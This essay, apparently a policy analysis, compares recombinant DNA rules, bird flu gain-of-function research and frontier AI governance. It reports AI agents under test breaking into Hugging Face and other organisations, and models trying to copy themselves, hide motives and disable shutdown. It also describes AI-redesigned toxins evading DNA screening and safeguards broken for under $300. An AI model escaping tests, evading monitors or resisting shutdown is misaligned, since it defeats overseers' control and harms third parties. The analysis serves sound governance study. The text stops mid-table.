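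The rules came under commercial pressure within months. In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, and a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH hadn't yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February, kept studying the clones, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the university wrote that it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

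Genentech, a company that Boyer co-founded in 1976, kept to the rules by using artificial genes. The restrictions on natural DNA from higher organisms didn't apply to these, and Genentech won the race. The restrictions existed because natural DNA might carry unknown viruses. Artificial genes don't have that problem, so although the exemption could be called a loophole, in this case the rules pushed a company towards a safer method.

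NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978. Biologists had discovered that genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, so the feared accidents looked less likely. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, also led a team that tested the original worry directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory, the team put DNA from a mouse cancer virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. In 1979, the team reported that the bacteria were much less dangerous to the mice than the virus itself.

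This experiment may be the best precedent for letting trusted people do risky research first. A public laboratory ran it in the strongest containment available, without pressure to stay ahead of a rival, and the result informed rules that already existed. Yi also attributes the loosening of those rules partly to commerce, since the scientists pressing for weaker rules increasingly had interests in patents and companies.

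The guidelines have lasted in revised form for 50 years. NIH (2026) published a draft replacement in August, covering all biohazards and not only altered DNA. There has been no known epidemic from recombinant DNA, but that says little about how well the rules would have contained a serious hazard, because the hazard was probably small all along. Berg, asked in 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*

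### The bird flu experiments

By early 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. It rarely passed from one person to another, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could do so easily. In 2011 two respected groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made laboratory versions that could pass between mammals. NIH had helped to pay for both groups' work. This is gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study them.

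The case closely resembles the argument for letting trusted AI developers do risky research first. Reputable people created a hazard under controlled conditions. They expected nature to produce it eventually, and they wanted to learn what to watch for.

Their defenders claimed two main benefits. Health agencies that knew which genetic changes mattered could look for them in wild and farmed birds and act before the virus reached people. Manufacturers could also prepare vaccines against the most threatening strains. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes much the same purposes for such research today.

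Critics replied that the same mutations might have different effects in another strain, and that safer experiments could answer many of the questions. They also thought that surveillance of animals was too thin and slow for a list of warning signs to help much. The outbreak of H5N1 in American dairy cattle partly supports both sides. Scientists did check samples for known signs of adaptation to mammals, as the defenders had hoped. But the virus had probably been spreading among cattle for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024, and a list of mutations can't help when cattle aren't being tested.

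The first dispute was about publication. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay, partly because they saw no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised versions and voted in favour of publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year.

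By then the board had few good choices. The viruses existed, news outlets around the world had reported the finding, and many scientists had seen the manuscripts. If the work had been reviewed before it began, reviewers could have considered a safer experiment or none at all.

About 40 flu scientists announced a 60-day moratorium in January 2012, which they extended to a year so that institutions and governments could discuss the risks. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released two new policy documents the month after the research resumed. A voluntary halt therefore worked here too, in a small field where the scientists mostly knew each other and depended on public grants.

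### How likely an accident is

The best-known estimate of the danger came in 2014 from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby. American high-containment laboratories had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), which they used to estimate a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. They then used models of how flu spreads to estimate a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a wide outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

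If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 1% to 10%. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect roughly a third of humanity and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Under these assumptions, the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year of work in one laboratory.

The estimate assumes that the altered virus would spread between people about as well as ordinary pandemic flu, though nobody knows whether it would. It also assumes that these laboratories have accidents as often as other high-containment laboratories. Fouchier objected strongly to the second assumption, pointing out that his staff were vaccinated and had antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan, and that his building had extra barriers. He calculated that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion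 years.

That is more than twice the age of the universe, while even the low end of the critics' range implies one pandemic in about 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier was right that a general average may overstate the risk at a particularly careful laboratory. But a figure like his depends on multiplying the failure rates of many safeguards as if no single cause could make several fail at once, and people can easily leave a mistake out of such a calculation. The AI developers whose models broke into other companies in 2026 had also believed that their test environments were sealed.

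Accidents soon made the argument less theoretical. In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a highly reputable laboratory operator, disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. It then found that it had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

### Fifteen years of rules

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, and it asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH later let several projects continue. During the pause, the government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to analyze the risks and benefits of this research. Gryphon found too little data on human error to predict how often accidents would happen, so it mostly compared the risks of different experiments.

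The pause ended in December 2017 with a new framework. A panel at the US health department would review any proposal likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. It had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The panel met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. The first projects it approved included some from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, and the public learned of those approvals from a journalist in 2019.

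Covid-19 and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan led the White House to overhaul its rules for risky pathogen studies in May 2024. The new policy covered more experiments than the old one, but fewer than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the risky projects.

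The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) goes much further than the earlier rules. It bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by giving a biological agent any of several properties, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment. The ban also covers reviving extinct pathogens and creating mirror organisms. An independent body will review borderline projects, and researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban largely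 excludes privately funded research, because stopping it would require new legislation.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict, and some think it is too vague to tell. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology fears the policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies issue their guidance, which was due in mid-November, and set up the review body. It has stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

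The bird flu experiments did lead to rules, but regular review began only after six years, and a ban came after almost fifteen. Most of these rules apply to laboratories, whereas the experiments were originally meant to help people prepare for a natural pandemic. Critics of the 2026 policy would add that rules written after a long and angry dispute may be clumsier than rules written before one.

### Which conditions hold for AI

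Biologists in the Asilomar case paused before doing the most worrying work, while the rules for bird flu research came after such work had been done. Several of the conditions that made Asilomar possible are missing in AI, so AI developers cannot simply copy it.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2011 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | Scientists who could meet in one conference centre | A few dozen specialists | A few leading companies, with others months behind |
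| Commercial stakes | Small but growing | Small | Very large |
| Who can stop it | Mainly public funders | Mainly public funders | Governments, through new laws |
| Containment | Bacteria that struggle to live outside the laboratory | Sealed laboratories and careful staff | Test environments that leaked repeatedly |

The most encouraging similarity is the small number of leading developers. A meeting of the heads of the frontier companies would be much smaller than Asilomar. But the companies just behind them would also have to wait, and some are in countries that might send nobody to such a meeting, or might send people who hide what their governments are doing.

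The clearest difference between biology and AI is money. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on rules just before recombinant DNA became a business, and only two years later researchers in the insulin race were ignoring them. AI became a business long ago. Public funders in biology could also enforce their rules by withdrawing grants, a power nobody has over AI. Both the 1976 guidelines and the 2026 policy are weakest where funding is private, as it is for nearly all frontier AI.

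Containment in biology is harder to compare with containment in AI. Small misaligned models are a bit like weakened bacteria, since they can't do much harm even if someone copies them. Frontier models have no weakened equivalent, because the abilities that make them dangerous also make them useful.

Rules also take time to write. NIH issued its guidelines two years after the 1974 letter, which is quick for a government. If a careful AI developer relied only on its lead of a few months over open-weight models, and rule-makers worked as fast as NIH did, open-weight models would have the capability more than a year before the rules arrived. Berg and his colleagues didn't need a lead, because they had asked everyone else to wait too.

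## Whether AI research has produced rules in advance

AI researchers have one clear success to compare with the recombinant DNA guidelines. Many companies that make custom genes for laboratories use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI could often redesign a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognised its gene. They helped get the software fixed before they made the finding public.

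### A weakness found and patched

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began the project in late 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available protein design tools to generate altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the total at roughly 76,000 designs. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful.

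The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool caught only about 23% of the altered toxins, and that detection sometimes fell to zero for versions of ricin. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after patches by the tools' makers, average detection was 97% for the versions most likely to still work. eWeek gives an average of 72%, probably because it counts all the versions, including many that would not have worked. The 23% was for a single tool and some others did better, so overall detection did not rise from 23% to 97%.

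The fix has held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved with upgrades. But the researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and the alternatives they recommend aren't ready for use.

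The team borrowed its approach to secrecy from computer security, where people who find a flaw often keep it secret until a patch exists. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. It published in *Science* in October 2025, once the patches were in wide use.

The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* had rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz's solution was to have a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, hold the sensitive data and code in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes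 a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to fund this permanently. The arrangement is at least a serious attempt at the selective sharing that flu experts had thought unworkable in 2012.

The study strongly supports the modest version of the argument. The researchers found a weakness early and gave the details to people who could fix it, and it hardly mattered whether anyone else would have done the same research. But they didn't set rules in advance in the strict sense, because the design tools were already widely available. They met the less demanding test of acting before any known misuse.

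They also produced a patch rather than a law, and a patch does nothing about a DNA company that doesn't screen its orders. Governments had started working on that problem separately, and President Trump signed an executive order on DNA screening in May 2025, five months before the paper came out. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, cited the paper as a reason for the government to update its controls. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* lists guidance or legislation on screening in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU, but describes these measures as too focused on known pathogens.

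### From tests to company policies

The DNA companies already agreed that their software should catch ricin. With a general-purpose AI model, people must first agree which abilities are dangerous enough to need special precautions. The usual method is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability chosen in advance at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces policies of this kind to a proposal METR made in 2023.

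Anthropic published the first one that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its promises were conditional. For example, if a model could significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

Risky research contributed less to these thresholds than one might expect. Dangerous-capability evaluations gave developers a way to check whether a model was approaching a threshold, but nobody had chosen the thresholds by building a model that could help make a weapon and studying it. The companies reasoned about how somebody might cause a catastrophe and what help that person would need. Anthropic left its highest levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet say which safeguards they would require, and the start-up Magic published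 thresholds before it had detailed tests for them. This approach is closer to what Berg and his colleagues did in 1974 than to the bird flu experiments. Somebody without a frontier model could have written most of the thresholds, and METR, which doesn't build frontier models, had proposed the idea of setting them.

Having a frontier model mattered more for applying a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for some models, including filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that some companies built similar filters. A company isn't the best judge of its own influence, but thezvi gives Anthropic the same credit in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post that criticises the company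 on other points.

Governments then helped to spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. The commitments were voluntary. By December 2025 METR could find twelve published policies, and they varied considerably:

| What the policy includes | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 |
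| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The last row draws most on research. Developers know that a weak test can miss a dangerous ability, as OpenAI's misleading result of zero in biology showed, but five of the twelve policies didn't commit them to testing thoroughly enough to avoid this.

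### From company policies to laws

The EU made the practice part of a legal regime. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how the makers of the most capable ones can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

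California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they check whether a model has reached them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, are similar. The main difference is that Illinois also requires independent audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The dates for Illinois in this table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the dates and reporting deadlines for the other two states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

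| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Define measurable tiers of risk and assess models against them | 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
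| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | File disclosure statements, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2027 |
| | | Publish a safety framework, pay for annual independent audits | 1 January 2028 |

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate their models nationwide.

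The idea of a safety framework clearly came from the companies and METR. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund call the company policies a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Other parts of the laws owe little to AI research. Legislators in many fields require companies to report accidents and protect whistleblowers, and neither idea depended on building a dangerous model. Anthropic's policy already provided for a third party to check each year whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments, before Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory for all large frontier developers.

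Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and California's law took effect a little over two years later, about as long as NIH took to produce its guidelines in the 1970s. The Illinois audits will start more than four years after Anthropic's first policy. Language models were mostly chat programs when Anthropic wrote that policy, but by early 2026 they were browsing the web, running code and carrying out long tasks on their own.

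California's law requires developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. This lets it cover abilities that nobody had thought of when the legislature passed it, whereas a law about one particular ability might have been useless by the time it took effect. In that sense California did set rules in advance, but the law leaves each developer to decide how much danger is acceptable.

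### Thresholds that their authors can move

The EU code also leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, but a developer can still set a threshold too high. Companies also have a reason to promise less if a law punishes them for breaking their own promises.

Anthropic is the best case because it wrote the first policy and has explained its changes in detail. It used to describe the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Strong protection against theft by state hackers is now one of the industry-wide recommendations.

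Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the split with a version of premise 1, that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for, which means it gave up the promise because of what competitors might do.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

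Anthropic gave another reason for the changes, which counts more heavily against premise 3. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

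Anthropic took the precautions anyway, which is to its credit, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case to make to others. It also found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so even better evidence might not have persuaded them.

Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research. Before February, one threshold was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised to explain, once a model reached it, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, after four more revisions, Anthropic would count the remaining threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if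 AI progress doubled for reasons that probably had to do with automation.

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't necessarily meet the second condition. METR measured well-specified tasks and compared one year with the next, while the policy refers to overall progress and compares it with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Both measures are reasonable, but whether Anthropic has met its own condition depends heavily on the wording, which Anthropic changed in the same months that its research was speeding up.

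In version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped its references to hacking without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within months, its Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious software flaws. In June, Anthropic asked Congress for a law that would cover four catastrophic risks, including hacking. Even a company that works at the frontier and thinks hard about these risks misjudged which ones to list, or at least changed its mind.

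The February changes have a reasonable defence. Williams and Freund disliked them at first, especially the loss of the pause commitment, but became more positive after a closer look. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about that is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. The blogger thezvi was more critical, writing that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

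Anthropic later stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make the 14-day wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. Williams and Freund may therefore have been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would ever slow down. But the 14-day wait still falls well short of a rule, because the company can cancel it.

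### The AI Kill Switch Act

Critics of early research can point out that politicians often act only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed a bill that would let the government order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

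Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. But a draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so someone had written it before the public knew about the accident that brought it attention.

The draft covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they make available to others, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the system and cut off its users, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down its system. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

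Research probably helped to shape the bill's list of incidents. Besides large-scale deaths and economic damage, the list includes an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or getting hold of its own weights without permission. Semafor reports that people have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. These behaviors were written into the bill without a disaster having to happen first.

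However, the draft counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exception makes sense because researchers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist being switched off, and a company that had to report every such result to the government might run fewer tests.

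But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the attack was not a reportable incident and gave the government no power to shut anything down. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that this environment was no longer controlled. That might not be enough, because the bill also exempts "other structured testing" and doesn't define it. The bill also might not cover the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack, because it is aimed at companies that make their technology available to others.

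Congress could fix this fairly easily by exempting only what happens inside the test environment. If a model being tested reaches someone else's computers, knowing that it was part of an experiment doesn't help their owners. As drafted, the bill doesn't make clear whether it covers the kind of accident that careful developers caused several times in 2026.

### Whether early rules suit the people who did the research

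Critics often accuse AI companies of shaping rules to serve themselves, which is called regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic faces this accusation when it argues for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

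The main duties in these laws fall on large developers, so the simplest accusation, that large companies want expensive rules because small competitors can't afford them, doesn't fit well. A more convincing complaint is that the laws mostly require what leading developers already do. Anthropic published a safety policy more than two years before California required one, and the company lists the laws among its policy's successes. Illinois lawmakers amended their bill partly to address concerns from Anthropic and others about who could carry out audits, what audits should include and how to protect company secrets. They also delayed the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station.

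Going first was meant to turn careful developers' habits into a minimum for everyone else, so a law that changes little at Anthropic may still be useful if it changes a lot at a company that had published nothing. But a developer that earns less than $500 million a year escapes the RAISE Act's main duties, however reckless it is. There are good economic reasons to spare start-ups, but doing so also spares some of the developers that careful companies say they are worried about.

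The companies' defenders reply that regulators would otherwise have no evidence. That is largely true of the strongest models, because outsiders can't test them without access. But that doesn't mean the companies should also choose the thresholds. METR proposed the policies without building frontier models, and government testers such as AISI can measure what a model does if a company gives them access. Drug companies run the trials of their own medicines, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough.

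Amodei now makes a similar argument. In June 2026 he wrote that existing transparency laws were not enough (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and said that authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. These criteria would cover Anthropic itself. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

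These proposals would burden Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that it only wants rules that suit it. Williams and Freund had complained in the spring that the company was lobbying for less than its own arguments called for, and by June that was less true. But Amodei would still be helping to choose the risks, the size limits and the length of the wait. Legislators who take up his ideas should check these details with people who have no stake in them, including those best able to identify what the proposals leave out. The experience with hacking is a reason to do so even if they trust him completely.

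### Which findings became rules

The most effective findings described a specific fault and reached people who could repair it. The DNA companies had a clear reason to install the patch, and it cost them little. The process required no new law and took about two years, most of it before the public knew about the problem.

Findings that AI models might soon help with weapons, hacking or AI research led to rules about procedure. Large developers have to write down their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test whether their models reach them, report accidents and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. Such rules are fairly easy to agree on because they don't require anyone to say exactly how dangerous a model is. Once a developer has a worrying result about a particular model, what happens next depends mostly on the developer's own policy, which it can rewrite.

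Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has led to proposals and to voluntary steps such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but none of the three state laws limits how fast a developer may let its models improve their successors. Research on this speedup is the hardest to do without adding to the danger, so the case for doing it first depends on early rules more than the case for any other research does. The break-ins during testing led developers to change their own procedures within weeks, but the bill that drew attention because of them may not cover such break-ins.

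## How to tell whether a developer can be trusted

When a developer gets a worrying result about one of its own models, it mostly decides for itself what to do next. That would be fine if Premise 4 is true, meaning that other people can tell in advance which developers will decide well and can step in when one of them doesn't.

People use the word "trustworthy" for at least five different things:

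- *Intentions*: what the people in charge want, and what they would give up to avoid harming others.
- *Competence*: whether they can do dangerous work without accidents or thefts.
- *Incentives*: whether investors, customers and rivals reward them for being careful or punish them for it.
- *Accountability*: whether anyone outside can make the developer stop, or make it pay for the harm it does.
- *Checkability*: whether outsiders can find out if what the developer tells them is true.

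Intentions, competence and incentives determine whether a developer is good. Accountability and checkability determine whether anyone else can know this and act on it.

An organisation can easily have some of these and lack others. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which sent out the contaminated flu sample in 2014, wanted to protect public health, had no shareholders and answered to elected politicians, but it fell short on competence. Volkswagen had very competent engineers and faced regulators who could fine it, but it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, mentions the scandal in his 2024 essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He reasons that if a carmaker can fool inspectors, a general-purpose technology will be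 even harder to check.

Strength in one respect can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a developer's good intentions matter less if an inspector can turn up unannounced and stop the research. Inspection works less well when a single accident could be catastrophic, because stopping the research afterwards doesn't help much.

### Why developers can't appoint themselves

Suppose five developers are considering the same project, which would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%.

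This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They treat each actor's estimate of a project as its true value plus a random error. Even if nobody is greedy or reckless, the actor with the highest estimate is the most likely to act, and has usually overestimated the project's value by a lot. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most optimistic of five actors overestimates the project by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of ten by 1.54.

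The unilateralist's curse is a serious problem for the idea that trusted developers should go first. Any developer can decide to go first without asking the others, so in practice those who go first are those who trust themselves. Clune may well have been right to publish his 2019 paper over the objections of people he respected. But he could have published it even if he had been wrong, and the objectors could not have reversed the decision afterwards.

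Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors in this position give less weight to their own judgement, and suggest three ways to do it. The actors can talk and pool what they know before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can reason that its own decision matters only if all the others have held back, and treat their restraint as evidence against going ahead. Or they can agree to follow a majority vote or an existing institution, even when they think it is mistaken.

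The obvious objection is that the same logic can block good projects. Suppose each of the five developers also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a project that would do more good than harm. The result then depends on how many have to agree:

| Who has to agree | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
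| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everybody a veto reverses the curse, because one person who wrongly thinks a good project is harmful can then stop it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also concede that their principle might not have done well in the past, since mavericks started many things that people now regard as progress. In the table, a majority vote looks much better than either letting anyone act alone or giving everyone a veto. It would also have let a maverick go ahead with a good idea if most people could recognise it as good.

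The figures in the table hold only if the developers make their mistakes independently, but five AI companies read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and earn money from the same decision. If their mistakes coincided perfectly, the chance that at least one goes ahead with a harmful project would fall to 10%, the same as the chance that a majority approves it, so voting would not reduce the risk. The 10% is probably too low, because all five have a financial reason to say yes. A vote would help more if it included people who gain nothing from the project.

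### What the safety gradings measure

If developers can't vouch for themselves, perhaps experts can. The best-known attempt is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, which also published the Statement on Superintelligence. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas for the summer 2026 edition (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. The industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

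The best overall grade in the December 2025 edition of this ranking was a C+, so first place is not necessarily a high mark. The institute isn't neutral, because it also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. For the 2025 editions, it gathered public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, but the experts set the grades based on this evidence.

A grading like this has some value because it rewards a company for writing and publishing good policies, but it can't detect a problem that the company hasn't noticed. The summer edition came out in early July, about two weeks before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations, so the experts could hardly have marked it down for the break-ins.

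The experts did single out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike, he conceded that he didn't know how Anthropic's system had been used. He added that even such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. People will disagree about the red lines, but a developer that doesn't know what a customer did with its model can't reassure anyone else about it, however good its intentions are.

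The research organisation FAR.AI has done a narrower assessment that tests products instead of documents. In July 2026, it measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300. A company can't do well on this test by writing a good policy, and the large gap suggests that some developers are more careful than others, at least with their products.

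OpenAI got this good result eight days after it admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Both can be true because FAR.AI tested a public product, not the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that most outside tests have the same limitation, since testers usually get the finished model shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

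### Promises kept and broken

A record of promises is better evidence of intentions than a policy is, especially if the promises were expensive to keep. Four developers have mixed records:

| Developer | Kept | Broken, missed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
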